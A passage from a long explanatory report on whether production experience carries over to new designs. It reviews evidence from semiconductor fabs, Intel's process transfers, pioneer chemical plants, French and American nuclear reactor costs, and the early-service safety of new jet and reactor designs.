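|---|---|---|
| Older to newer generation, first year | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Older to newer generation, later years | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Other products to main product | 0.6 | 1.7 |
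| Main product to other products | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The last two rows come from a simpler version of the model. A share of 2.9 would mean that making a unit of the old product taught the plant more about the new product than making a unit of the new one did. That seems unlikely, and the estimate is too imprecise to take literally. Its 95% range, about 0.6 to 5.3, is compatible with complete carry-over and with the 0.7 that Benkard found at Lockheed, but excludes the near-zero values that Irwin and Klenow found for most DRAMs.

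The estimate for later years is indistinguishable from zero, so the benefit seems to come mainly in the first year, when the plant has made few of the new units. Managers gave examples of how the benefit arose. Engineers rearranged the testing equipment to handle several generations, and the plant learned to introduce changes in a batch instead of one at a time.

Egelman and colleagues found no significant transfer of experience between the main product and dissimilar ones. Making the main product clearly taught the plant little about the others, since the data rule out a carry-over share much above 0.5. The estimate for the other direction is so uncertain that the data can't rule out even complete carry-over.

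Transfer explains only part of the benefit of making generations side by side, since the effect of G falls by about a quarter when the model includes transfer. The rest could come from another advantage of joint production, or from something else that improved as the product line grew. Egelman and colleagues checked for a general time trend and found none. They also used incoming orders, which the factory didn't control, to test whether managers were choosing a different mix in good weeks. The estimated effect of G was similar in that test but much less certain.

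The plant also showed no forgetting. It retained an estimated 100% of its experience from week to week, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the 4% monthly loss at Lockheed. But this plant's output grew more than 16-fold over the decade, and it never had a slump like Lockheed's.

### Why the studies disagree

Product type can't be the whole explanation, because θ ranges from zero to 0.36 among DRAMs alone, even when estimated with a single method. The size of the step between generations may matter more. Irwin and Klenow quote the view that learning is specific to each chip because each one needs its own fabrication process and photomasks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern. The plant Egelman studied could reuse much more, because its main product kept the same shape and use and its workers assembled and tested components.

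The choice of measure probably matters too. Irwin and Klenow had to infer costs from market shares, and a firm can have a small share because it built a small factory, even if its yields are excellent. Egelman and colleagues had data on what the plant produced each week. The study with the most direct data found the strongest carry-over, so the price-based studies may be missing some of it. However, Egelman's company was an industry leader, and a company that lost its experience with every new product might not have survived long enough to be studied.

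The results also depend on method. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, the learning rate is only 4.5% if experience includes only wafers made by the same foundry with the same process. It rises to 12.4% if the foundry's other processes count too, and to 22.3% if foundries in other countries do. Late entrants such as China started with lower prices than the pioneers had, and their prices then fell slowly. In a model that ignores what they learned from others, this will look like slow learning. Irwin and Klenow mention an earlier study in which Gruber found no significant learning in DRAMs after allowing for time and current output. If a change of method can remove the evidence of learning itself, a θ of zero isn't very strong evidence of a complete reset.

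Experience seems to carry over between chip generations, but unevenly and mostly from the generation just before. None of these studies measures carry-over between generations in both DRAMs and EPROMs with the same method, so Gruber's disagreement with Irwin and Klenow remains open.

### From the development line to the factory

A chipmaker can lose experience even within a single generation. Engineers usually develop a process on one production line and then move it to the factories that will use it in volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that some of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they developed the process, and the company in effect loses it in the move. Companies did better with new processes if they had a dedicated development facility near the factory and both used the same equipment.

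Hatch and Mowery also found that new processes slow down learning on old ones, because engineers leave the old lines to fix the new. This slowdown is an effect of a new generation that θ doesn't capture. It fits their broader argument that yields improve because engineers work on them, not simply because the factory makes more chips. Similarly, a manager at Egelman's plant said that the company concentrated its improvements on newer products.

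Intel tried to prevent the loss by copying everything about a process when moving it into its factories. McDonald recounts in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that moving a process once involved so few variables that engineers could easily trace a problem, but that this became harder with the one-micron generation, named for the size of its circuit features (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter). In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) blames the engineers' own uncontrolled changes for limiting output when Intel moved that process into its factories.

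Under the new policy, called Copy Exactly, every factory had to use the same equipment and recipe. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship program, an Intel leader says the copying extended to the air conditioning, floor tiles and paint. The engineers disliked the policy because they wanted to tune their own lines. They asked for a vote, but the speaker overruled them.

Gasser reports that the method raised output in three later generations, at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 microns. Gasser worked for Intel, and much else changed between those generations, so the size of the effect is uncertain. IBM relied more on communication. Irwin and Klenow quote its engineers, who regularly compared yield problems between a plant in Germany and one in Vermont and reported that yields rose at both. Both approaches preserve experience when a process moves between buildings, which is different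 from carrying it over to the next process.

### Intel's newest processes

Intel's 18A process shows how difficult a large step can still be. Intel began volume production on 18A in the second half of 2025. Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that the yield reached 70% in November 2026. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that yields had been very poor when he took the job.

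The 70% figure is hard to compare with others. According to 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认* (2026), a Chinese news report, Tan didn't specify whether it was the share of chips that pass basic tests or the share that Intel can sell, which also depends on speed and power use. The figure also depends on chip size. If defects land at random and 70% of chips of one size escape them, only 49% of chips twice as large would.

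Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in June 2026 that 18A was late partly because the company had tried to take too big a step. He added that the next process, 14A, had better performance and yield than 18A did at the same stage of development, as reported in TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). In August, he said that Intel hadn't seen defects fall as quickly as 14A's since its 22-nanometer process of the early 2010s. That comparison has some problems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, because 14A is still about two years from mass production and inspection tools have improved so much that Intel may now count different things as defects.

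These statements fit the idea that experience carries over from the previous generation, but Zinsner made both of his at investment-bank conferences. 14A could also be going well because it is a smaller step or because the equipment is better, and Intel hasn't published figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

### First-of-a-kind plants

A chipmaker can run many trial wafers through a new process before it sells anything, but a chemical company often has to build the whole plant to find out how well a new process works at full size. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, examined 44 plants that 34 oil, chemical and minerals companies had built in North America over the previous 15 years. Most were the first built to a new design, and a few were standard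 plants included for comparison.

More than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Start-up took seven months on average and 34 months in one case. An earlier phase of the research looked at ten projects for new kinds of energy plant. The developers of all ten had to raise their cost estimates sharply. They built four of the plants, three of which performed poorly.

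Merrow and colleagues fitted an equation to the plants' early performance. How much of the technology was new and whether the plant processed solid materials explained most of the variation. Plants with more unproven technology tended to perform worse. In a second equation, errors in the cost estimates depended mainly on how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes were not principal causes, although companies tended to blame them.

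This study measures how new each plant was, not how much its builder had learned from earlier ones, so it doesn't estimate a carry-over share. Its prediction for a given design would be the same for a very experienced company as for a beginner. Still, the pattern resembles the one that appears when estimators split an aircraft's learning curve into old and new parts, since problems are concentrated in whatever is unproven.

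The equations also have a practical advantage over θ, because a planner can judge how much of a plant is unproven before it is built. Merrow and colleagues found that planners rarely used this information. Planners' financial analyses routinely assumed that a pioneer plant would run well from the start, which made new technologies look better than they should have compared with old ones.

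## Does building one reactor design make the next design cheaper?

Reactor builders get far less practice than aircraft or chip makers. The French utility EDF, which ran one of the world's most standardized nuclear programs, built 58 reactors of six types, with at most 18 of any one type. The French and American records suggest that repeating a design lowers costs modestly if the same firm manages construction. There is little evidence in either record that experience with one design makes the next one cheaper, and later designs have usually cost more.

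### How analysts measure a reactor's cost

Most studies compare overnight cost, which is what a reactor would cost if its builder could finish it overnight. It covers labor, materials, equipment and engineering, but not interest on money borrowed during construction. Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues object in *Better late than never, but never late is better* that this leaves out much of the cost of delays, because interest builds up for years before a late reactor sells any electricity.

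Construction time usually means the time from the start of building to the reactor's connection to the grid. The architect-engineer is the firm that supervises construction and coordinates the contractors. Some utilities, such as EDF, do this job themselves.

First-of-a-kind cost is the cost of the first plant built to a new design. As *Can They Compete?* (2024) explains, it allows for unexpected complications, and forecasters assume that later plants will be cheaper. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites an international guideline for advanced reactors that uses a learning rate of 6%. The historical rates cited in *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) range from 2% to 15%, depending on the country and the design, but some researchers have found that costs rose with experience.

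### Same firm, same model

The most detailed test is *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013). It covers 99 American reactors and 29 pairs of French reactors, for a total of 128 observations. Each French pair counts as one observation because the French accounts give costs only by pair.

For each reactor, they counted the reactors the country had already completed and split that count into four groups, by whether the architect-engineer was the same and whether the model was the same. They then estimated separate equations for overnight cost and construction time, because delays raise costs but a utility may also choose to spend more to finish sooner. To isolate the effect of delay on cost, they used expected growth in electricity demand, which affects how urgently a utility wants the plant but presumably not what the plant costs to build.

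The numbers below are roughly the percentage change that follows from 1% more experience. The last column adds the direct effect on cost to the indirect effect through construction time.

| Experience | Direct effect on cost | Effect on construction time | Combined effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same model | −0.142 | 0.009 | −0.12 |
| Same firm, other models | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.08 |
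| Other firms, same model | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| Other firms, other models | −0.068 | 0.141 | 0.20 |

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that only experience building the same reactor model at the same firm lowered costs. When they counted all of a firm's experience, or all firms' experience with a model, the saving was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that much of the useful knowledge stays with the firm that manages the site and isn't passed on through the drawings.

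Experience with other reactor models had no significant direct effect on cost, but it was associated with longer construction times, whichever firm had gained it. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel conclude that builders can't directly transfer what they learned on one model to another. But a failure to transfer wouldn't explain the longer construction times. That would require negative transfer, where experience with one model slows work on another, or an unmeasured factor that also lengthened construction and grew with the number of completed reactors.

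A hidden cause, such as the growth of American safety rules, seems more likely. The largest effect by far comes from other firms' work on other models. That measure is close to a count of the reactors the country had finished, and safety rules were multiplying as that count grew. The equations include a general time trend, but it may not fully account for the added rules. The effect of a firm's own work on other models is also uncertain, because it disappeared when Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured experience with a different formula.

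Building several models at once also slowed construction. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measured how concentrated a country's current construction was on a few models, using an index equal to 1 minus the G from Egelman's factory. A country building five models in equal numbers scores 0.2, and one building two scores 0.5. The estimates imply that construction takes about 16% less time in the second country. The researchers found the same pattern in construction times across six countries, including Japan and South Korea. They suggest that a mix of reactors strains suppliers and gives the safety regulator more designs to assess. At Egelman's plant, by contrast, making several generations side by side raised output.

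### How much does the second reactor save?

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate the combined effect at −0.124 and conclude that the second reactor of a model costs 12.4% less than the first. Their main equation implies a saving of about 8%. It relates the logarithm of cost to the logarithm of experience, as Escobar Rangel and Berthélemy (2014) state explicitly in the slides for a talk with the same title. The coefficient −0.124 is therefore the exponent b in Wright's formula, which gives a learning rate of 1 − 2^(−0.124).

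Zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added one to the count of earlier reactors. In that case, going from the first reactor to the second is one doubling, and the second costs 8% less. The abstract of the published version, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), repeats the main finding without giving a percentage.

Still, 12.4% may be close to the saving on the second reactor. As a check, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel replaced the logarithm with 1/(1 + X), where X is the number of earlier reactors. This version implies a saving of about 14% on the second reactor and a further 5% on the third. The uncertainty in the main estimate also allows a learning rate from about 3% to 13%. Neither version implies a further 12% saving on every additional reactor.

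### The dispute over French costs

Until 2012, the costs of individual French reactors weren't public. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, estimated them from total construction spending in each year. Spending on a reactor typically rises to a peak and then falls, so Grubler assumed this pattern for every reactor and found the costs that best matched the yearly totals. By this estimate, the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation. Grubler called this "negative learning", a phrase that appeared in the title of a widely cited 2010 article.

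France's state audit office then published the actual costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012) and found that the last pair cost only 1.5 times as much as the first.

The measured change in cost depends on which reactors one compares. The pair at Chooz cost almost twice as much as the first French pair, but the next and last pair, at Civaux, cost 23% less than Chooz. If we compare whole types, the official figures show an increase of about 65% from the first type to the last. The estimates by type in Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012) imply that costs rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7.

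The indirect method seems to have failed mainly at the end of the program. Grubler estimated that one of the Civaux reactors was by far the most expensive in France, but the accounts show that the pair was fairly cheap for its type. Grubler had warned that the results were unreliable after 1990, when EDF had so few reactors under construction that a small error in assigning the spending could greatly change the estimated cost of each. The official figures are more reliable, but they still show a substantial increase in costs.

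### Cheaper copies of more expensive designs

Costs can fall within every design and still rise over a whole program. Suppose a utility builds four reactors of one design and then four of another. The learning rate is 10% for both, but the new design starts out 30% more expensive:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 90 | 85 | 81 | 89 |
| New design | 130 | 117 | 110 | 105 | 116 |

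The utility cut costs by 19% on each design. But a plot of all eight reactors in order shows costs rising with experience, so someone who sees it may wrongly conclude that the utility is getting worse at its job.

In the example, the first reactor of the new design costs 60% more than the last of the old one. If none of the old experience carried over, that would explain only a rise from 81 back to the utility's starting cost of 100. The rest of the increase must come from something else, such as a more complicated design, higher wages or stricter rules.

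The French figures partly follow this pattern. The table below uses the costs that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque list for each pair, in 2010 euros per kilowatt:

| Type | Size (megawatts) | Pairs | First pair | Average of later pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 3 | 836 | 893 | +7% |
| CP1 | 900 | 9 | 1,217 | 1,047 | −14% |
| CP2 | 900 | 5 | 1,120 | 1,125 | 0% |
| P4 | 1,300 | 4 | 1,531 | 1,191 | −22% |
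| P′4 | 1,300 | 6 | 1,358 | 1,192 | −12% |
| N4 | 1,450 | 2 | 1,635 | 1,251 | −23% |

Later reactor pairs were cheaper on average in four of the six types, but costs didn't keep falling. The second P4 pair cost 24% less than the first, but the fourth cost more than the second. This looks more like the one-time expense of a first-of-a-kind plant than a steady learning curve. The site also mattered a great deal. Of the three CP1 pairs EDF finished in 1981, the one at Tricastin cost 46% more than the one at Gravelines.

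Even a complete reset can't easily explain why the first N4 pair cost almost twice as much as the first CP0 pair. However, the CP0 figure probably understates the cost of starting with no experience, because EDF built its early reactors under license from the American company Westinghouse, with existing American plants as a model.

The statistical evidence for learning within French reactor types is weaker than the table might suggest. Reactor size, total experience and construction time all rose together in France, so an ordinary regression can't separate their effects. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore used principal component regression, which first combines overlapping variables into a few independent ones. Each earlier reactor of the same type was associated with a cost reduction of about 0.6%, and each earlier reactor of the same size with a further 0.5%, but each earlier reactor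 of any kind was associated with a cost increase of 1.2%.

One more reactor of the same type belongs to all three groups, so the effects almost cancel out. On these numbers, costs stayed roughly level when builders repeated a type and rose when they switched to a new one. In ordinary regressions, the effect of repeating a type was not statistically significant.

### Rising costs within American designs

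The American record looks worse. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four standard designs that American utilities built most often and found that costs rose within each. The first plant was the cheapest in three designs and among the cheapest in the fourth. For the industry as a whole, the learning rate was −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who estimated what repetition saves when other things stay the same. Eash-Gates and colleagues tracked what plants of each design actually cost. Several firms managed construction of the same American designs, so much of the repetition wasn't the kind that saved money. Even real savings of 8% per doubling would be hard to notice if other costs were climbing much faster, and a utility deciding whether to build faces the combined cost.

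### Why did costs rise?

Changing safety rules explain much of the increase in the United States. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a count of American safety guidelines that grew from three in 1970 to 143 in 1978. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American reactors took about 31% longer to build. Their equations imply that this delay made the reactors 50% to 60% more expensive, which would cancel the savings from several doublings of experience. The accident had no detectable effect on French construction.

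Rules that change during construction are especially expensive because workers have to redo finished work. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in the cost of one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987. A government database from the time lists new regulations, constant redesign, rework and low morale as causes. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules account for only part of that increase.

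In France, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, but their new designs probably contributed more to this than their size did. EDF never built a larger reactor without also changing the design, so Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013) acknowledge in *Revisiting the Nuclear Power Construction Costs Escalation Curse* that their result doesn't rule out economies of scale. In the combined French and American data, a 10% larger reactor costs about 5% less per megawatt, even after allowing for its longer construction time.

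Grubler also blames the design changes, and argues that EDF and its partners made them mainly for economic and industrial reasons. They wanted larger reactors, more French components and a design free of the Westinghouse license. Safety improved, but in Grubler's view that contributed little to the cost. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque attribute more of the cost to safety, because the reactors with better safety indicators cost more. They also note that French wages rose much faster than the price index used to adjust the costs for inflation, so part of the apparent increase reflects wages rather than the reactors themselves.

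Work at the site also became less productive. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, labor productivity at recent American plants was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected. This may help explain why repetition lowers costs less for reactors than for airplanes. Workers assemble airplanes in the same factory each time, while a reactor builder often has to recruit a new workforce and organize a new site.

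The effect of losing suppliers and skills is harder to assess. Portugal-Pereira and colleagues list a shortage of skilled labor and poor quality control among the reasons for recent delays, but say the causes are difficult to isolate. American utilities began only two nuclear projects after the 1990s. In both the United States and France, construction resumed with a new design after a long lull, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of forgetting during the lull from the effect of losing experience because the design changed.

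South Korea is the best counterexample. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, in which South Korea's costs fell continuously, even after it switched from imported reactors to its own design. A single utility designs, builds and runs all of the country's reactors, and it started with large foreign models that others had already tested. This fits the finding that savings depend on keeping the same builder, and suggests that a new design need not raise costs. But Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently verified cost figures from South Korea, Japan and China are largely missing.

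### Recent reactors

The newest American reactors are two Westinghouse AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2020, with construction still under way, their estimated cost was $25 billion, up from $14 billion initially, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. The owners of another pair in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Both Vogtle reactors have since started up, but a total for the pair can't show how much less the second one cost than the first.

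Mark Cooper, a critic of nuclear power, found that second and third reactors at the same site cost substantially less than the first in the older American data. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights quotes him on this in *Positive Lessons Extracted From Cooper's Paper On French Nuclear Experience*. Some of that saving may come from sharing roads, cranes and buildings rather than from learning.

Britain is trying to repeat a whole plant at Sizewell C, which will use the same reactor design as Hinkley Point C, still under construction. The government argues that copying Hinkley will reduce the risks, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was skeptical. Its report *Sizewell C* (2026) puts the likely construction cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion and notes that other projects with this reactor design have run up to 14 years late.

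Sizewell C is nearly identical to Hinkley Point C, but the company plans to build it very differently, according to Spencer (2026), who writes on the developer's behalf in *Why building a copy gives Sizewell C an advantage*. The new methods may well be better, but they will make the Hinkley workers' experience with the old ones less useful. Making the same part again doesn't guarantee fewer defects either. Pashby (2026), in *More issues reported during manufacture of Sizewell C's reactor vessels*, writes that the French factory making the vessels has filed more reports of faulty work than it did for Hinkley. Stricter reporting could explain some of the increase.

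China has had the most opportunity to learn by repetition. Portugal-Pereira and colleagues count 39 reactors that started operating worldwide between 2011 and 2016, 23 of them in China. Chinese builders also finish faster than the global median. But without verified costs for successive reactors of the same design, faster construction is only indirect evidence that the reactors are getting cheaper.

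France will provide a more direct test of whether building one design makes the next cheaper. Its first EPR, Flamanville 3, was initially budgeted at €3.3 billion and ended up costing €23 billion in 2023 money, according to the Institut Avant-garde's *Relancer le nucléaire* (2025). EDF now plans six reactors of a revised design, the EPR2. At the time of that report, it expected them to cost €79.9 billion, or about €13.3 billion each. The EPR2 estimate can't be compared directly with Flamanville's total cost, because it is an overnight cost, which excludes interest.

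The estimated cost of the six EPR2s has also kept rising, from €51.7 billion to €67.4 billion in 2023 and €72.8 billion in December 2025, all in 2020 prices, according to nuclear-news' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, France's auditor warns* (2026). That is a 41% increase before construction has started. EDF plans to begin in 2027 with a pair at Penly, which will serve as the model for the other four.

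## Are new designs less safe in their first years?

A new design can be safer than the one it replaces and still be at its most dangerous when it first enters service. Suppose an airline replaces an old airplane model with a new one, and the two models have these fatal accidents per million flights:

| Years in service | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 4–10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 11 onward | 1 | 0.2 |

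The new model is at least four times as safe as the old one was at the same age. But if the airline switches in the old model's twentieth year, the accident rate rises from 1 to 1.5 per million flights. If the new model makes a million flights in its first three years, the switch causes half an extra accident on average. If it then makes five million flights in the next seven years, the switch prevents 2.5 accidents on average over that period.

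A better design lowers the whole learning curve, like a smaller *a* in Wright's formula, but lost experience puts the people who build, fly and repair the airplane back on the steep early part of that curve. Either effect can be larger at first, so we need data to tell whether a switch is dangerous in the short run. An average over many years can hide a higher accident rate in the early ones. Over its first ten years, the new model in the table has four accidents in six million flights, or 0.67 per million, which looks better than the old model's 1 per million.

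### Accident rates by jet generation

The longest comparison, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* by the manufacturer Airbus, covers most Western-built passenger and cargo jets from 1958 to 2025 and sorts them into four generations by cockpit and control technology. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an airplane or damages it too badly to be worth repairing.

| Generation | In service from | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
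|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In a fly-by-wire airplane, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can refuse a command that would make the airplane stall.

Each rate is an average over ten years, and Airbus stops plotting a generation when it no longer makes a million flights a year. The first-generation figure therefore describes roughly the 1970s, and the fourth-generation figure 2016 to 2025. Air traffic control, weather forecasting and pilot training all improved in between, and some safety equipment went into old airplanes as well as new ones. Airbus credits electronic displays and terrain warnings for an 87% drop in collisions with the ground between generations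 2 and 3. But in 1975 US regulators ordered airlines to install an early terrain warning system in their existing jets. Weener (1992), in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, reports that such collisions among US airlines then fell from several a year to zero for a long period.

Comparing generations 3 and 4 avoids this problem, because both rates cover the same decade. The newer generation had less than a third as many fatal accidents per flight. Some of that gap may reflect how the older jets are used, since old jets often end up hauling cargo. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2001) gives 0.71 serious accidents per million scheduled passenger flights in the 1990s, against 5.82 for cargo, charter, training and other flights. First-generation jets had 25.5 accidents of all kinds per million flights in that decade, about ten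 times the average for all jets, though by then their designs were more than 30 years old. Airbus points out that hull losses are also a biased measure, because owners write off an old airplane after damage they would have repaired on a new one.

Even so, the technology probably explains much of the improvement. Fatal accidents from loss of control in flight, which fly-by-wire is meant to prevent, were 91% less common in generation 4 than in generation 3. Accidents in which airplanes ran off the runway were only 60% less common. If better airlines were the whole explanation, the two differences should be more similar.

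Airbus has an interest in this result, since its airplanes made 79% of the fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also puts the Boeing 737 MAX, which first flew passengers in 2017, in generation 3 because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls. This fits Airbus's definitions, but it means "generation" here refers to a type of technology, not the age of a design.

The fourth-generation rate also leaves out the worst accident of 2025. In June an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Airbus excludes accidents whose cause has not been established, and so does Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). India's preliminary report found that both engines' fuel switches moved to the cutoff position about three seconds after liftoff, but did not explain how or why (James, *Air India 171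 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*, 2026). The investigation missed an October 2026 target. On November 18 the government told India's Supreme Court that the final report could be ready in two or three weeks (Hindustan Times, *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*, 2026).

Including the crash would not change the ranking. Fourth-generation jets made between 100 and 200 million flights in the last decade, so one more accident would add 0.005 to 0.01 to a rate of 0.04. The crash is also weak evidence about the dangers of a new design, because the 787 had been in service since 2011.

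### The first years of a new jet

Airbus's charts cannot show whether a generation is more dangerous in its first years than later, because they begin in each generation's tenth year. The first point for generation 4, in 1997, combines the A320's early crashes with the safer years that followed.

A more useful chart in Boeing's 2001 summary lines up four groups of jets by years since introduction. Accident rates start high and fall steeply within the first few years, and the first-generation jets start by far the highest. The 2026 edition likewise describes dramatic improvements in fatal accident rates during the first decade of jet travel.

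The first jets may be a poor guide to later ones, though. Weener, who was Boeing's chief engineer for safety, notes that earlier propeller airliners landed slowly, needed only short runways and were fairly forgiving to fly. Jets were new to pilots, airports and controllers at the same time. Weener suggests the early jets' high accident rate could reflect old technology in a new operating environment. Pilots who moved from one jet to another in 1985 had much less to relearn.

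The chart also can't separate the effect of a design's age from that of the calendar year. A jet introduced in 1960 reaches its fifth year of service in 1965, so a falling curve could mean that people learned to handle that jet or that flying in general became safer. A better test would compare new and mature types in the same year on similar routes.

The A320 is the clearest case of a safe design with a bad start. It was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls, and it entered service in the spring of 1988. That June, one flew into trees during a low pass at an air show in Habsheim, France, killing three people. In February 1990 another crashed just short of the runway in Bangalore, killing 92, and in January 1992 a third hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87. But by the end of 2025 the original A320 family had lost 32 airplanes in roughly 190 million flights, or 0.17 per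 million.

Official investigators concluded that in all three crashes the crew had let a working airplane get too low. At Strasbourg, they thought the pilots had probably set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a slope of 3.3 degrees. The cockpit display showed the two settings almost identically. The two pilots had only about 220 hours on the A320 between them. So the accident involved both a crew with little experience on the A320 and a design flaw that became obvious only in use, and Airbus later changed the display.

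### How a few accidents can mislead

Three accidents in a type's first years are too few to establish its accident rate, because its true risk could have been high enough to produce almost nine on average, or low enough to produce fewer than one.

The supersonic Concorde is an extreme example of how one crash can change the accident rate of an aircraft with few flights. It had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one crashed near Paris and its hull-loss rate rose from zero to 12.05 per million flights, among the worst in Boeing's 2001 table. The whole fleet had made only about 83,000 flights in 24 years, fewer than a popular new airliner may make in its first year or two. With one loss in that many flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 67 per million.

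Comparing early and late totals can also mislead, by making a design seem to have become safer as people learned to use it. The MD-11, a three-engine jet that McDonnell Douglas derived from its DC-10, lost five airplanes in fewer than a million flights by the end of 2000, a rate of 5.2 per million. Boeing's later totals imply a rate of about 2.6 per million since then. This drop is weak evidence of learning, because all five early losses occurred between 1997 and 1999, after six full years of service without one. Even if the risk had never changed, chance alone would put at least five of the jet's 11 losses in the earlier period about one time in five.

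More recent types show little sign of an early surge in crashes. Boeing's 2026 table lists eight that entered service after 2006. Five have no hull losses, not counting the Air India crash. The A350 and the A320neo have one each, from runway collisions with a coast guard plane in Tokyo and a fire truck in Lima. The exception is the 737 MAX, which crashed twice in its first two years.

New airplanes still have new faults, but those faults now kill people less often. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013, some 15 months after its first passenger flight, because its lithium batteries had overheated and burned. An engine on a Qantas A380 burst over Indonesia in 2010, three years after that type entered service. Nobody died in either case. Counts of fatal accidents miss both problems, so incidents and groundings are better evidence of the effects of inexperience.

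### What carried over between jet fighters

Military jets crash often enough to give better statistics. In the 1960s RAND studied how many aircraft the US Air Force would lose in peacetime, partly to work out how many it had to buy. Mooz (1966), in *Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, fitted a simple formula relating the total number of aircraft of each model lost to the model's total flying hours. To predict losses for a future model, Mooz used the first-flight dates of similar aircraft with the same kind of mission. The method therefore allowed risk to change as a model accumulates hours and to differ between older and newer designs, which are the two effects in the table at the start of this section.

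Ten years later, *A Second Look at Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition* (Mooz, 1976) checked the results against 12 more years of data. The loss rate of individual aircraft systems kept falling over their flying lives. As with the airline chart, general improvements in training and airfields could partly explain the decline.

*Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* (Kamins, 1968) examined more directly whether experience with one model makes the next one safer. It used accident and loss data for every jet fighter that had seen substantial Air Force use by 1963, and compared four factors: landing speed, number of engines (one or two), similarity to an earlier model, and time in service.

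Kamins found that extensive know-how from a maker's earlier model may add at least as much to a fighter's safety as a second engine. If one engine fails, the pilot of a twin-engine fighter can often fly home on the other, while the pilot of a single-engine fighter may have to eject. Landing speed mattered less than either know-how or a second engine.

The finding deserves some caution because the Air Force had only about a dozen types of jet fighter in that period, which is few for comparing four factors, and Kamins's own wording is tentative. Fighters that resembled their predecessors were probably also less ambitious. Convair, for example, developed the F-106 interceptor from its F-102 and kept the same basic delta-wing layout. If such a fighter is safer, its maker may have learned from the earlier one, or the fighter may simply contain less unproven technology. Merrow and colleagues faced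 the same ambiguity with chemical plants, where the share of unproven technology predicted poor performance regardless of who built the plant.

Kamins also found that safety improved with years of service only as long as the Air Force kept up regular maintenance and kept improving the aircraft. Hatch and Mowery similarly argue that yields in chip factories rise because engineers work to improve them.

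For forecasting, Kamins preferred a hyperbolic model of reliability growth to the learning curve because it followed the trends more accurately, was easier to use and gave meaningful margins of error. Accident rates can fall with experience without following Wright's formula, so a learning rate estimated from labor hours shouldn't be used to predict crashes.

### Are young reactors more dangerous?

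Reactor accidents are far too rare for this kind of analysis, but unplanned shutdowns are common enough. A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when a measurement leaves its safe range, and in the mid-1980s this happened several times a year at a typical American reactor. If mature reactors averaged four shutdowns a year and new ones eight, a group of 19 new reactors would have about 152 in a year instead of 76, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

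New reactors generally shut down more often at first, as operators discover faulty parts and badly adjusted instruments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the first two years of operation at 19 newly licensed reactors to identify specific trouble areas. It enclosed the study in a letter to the company building the Vogtle plant so that the company could use it before starting the plant up (NRC, 1986).

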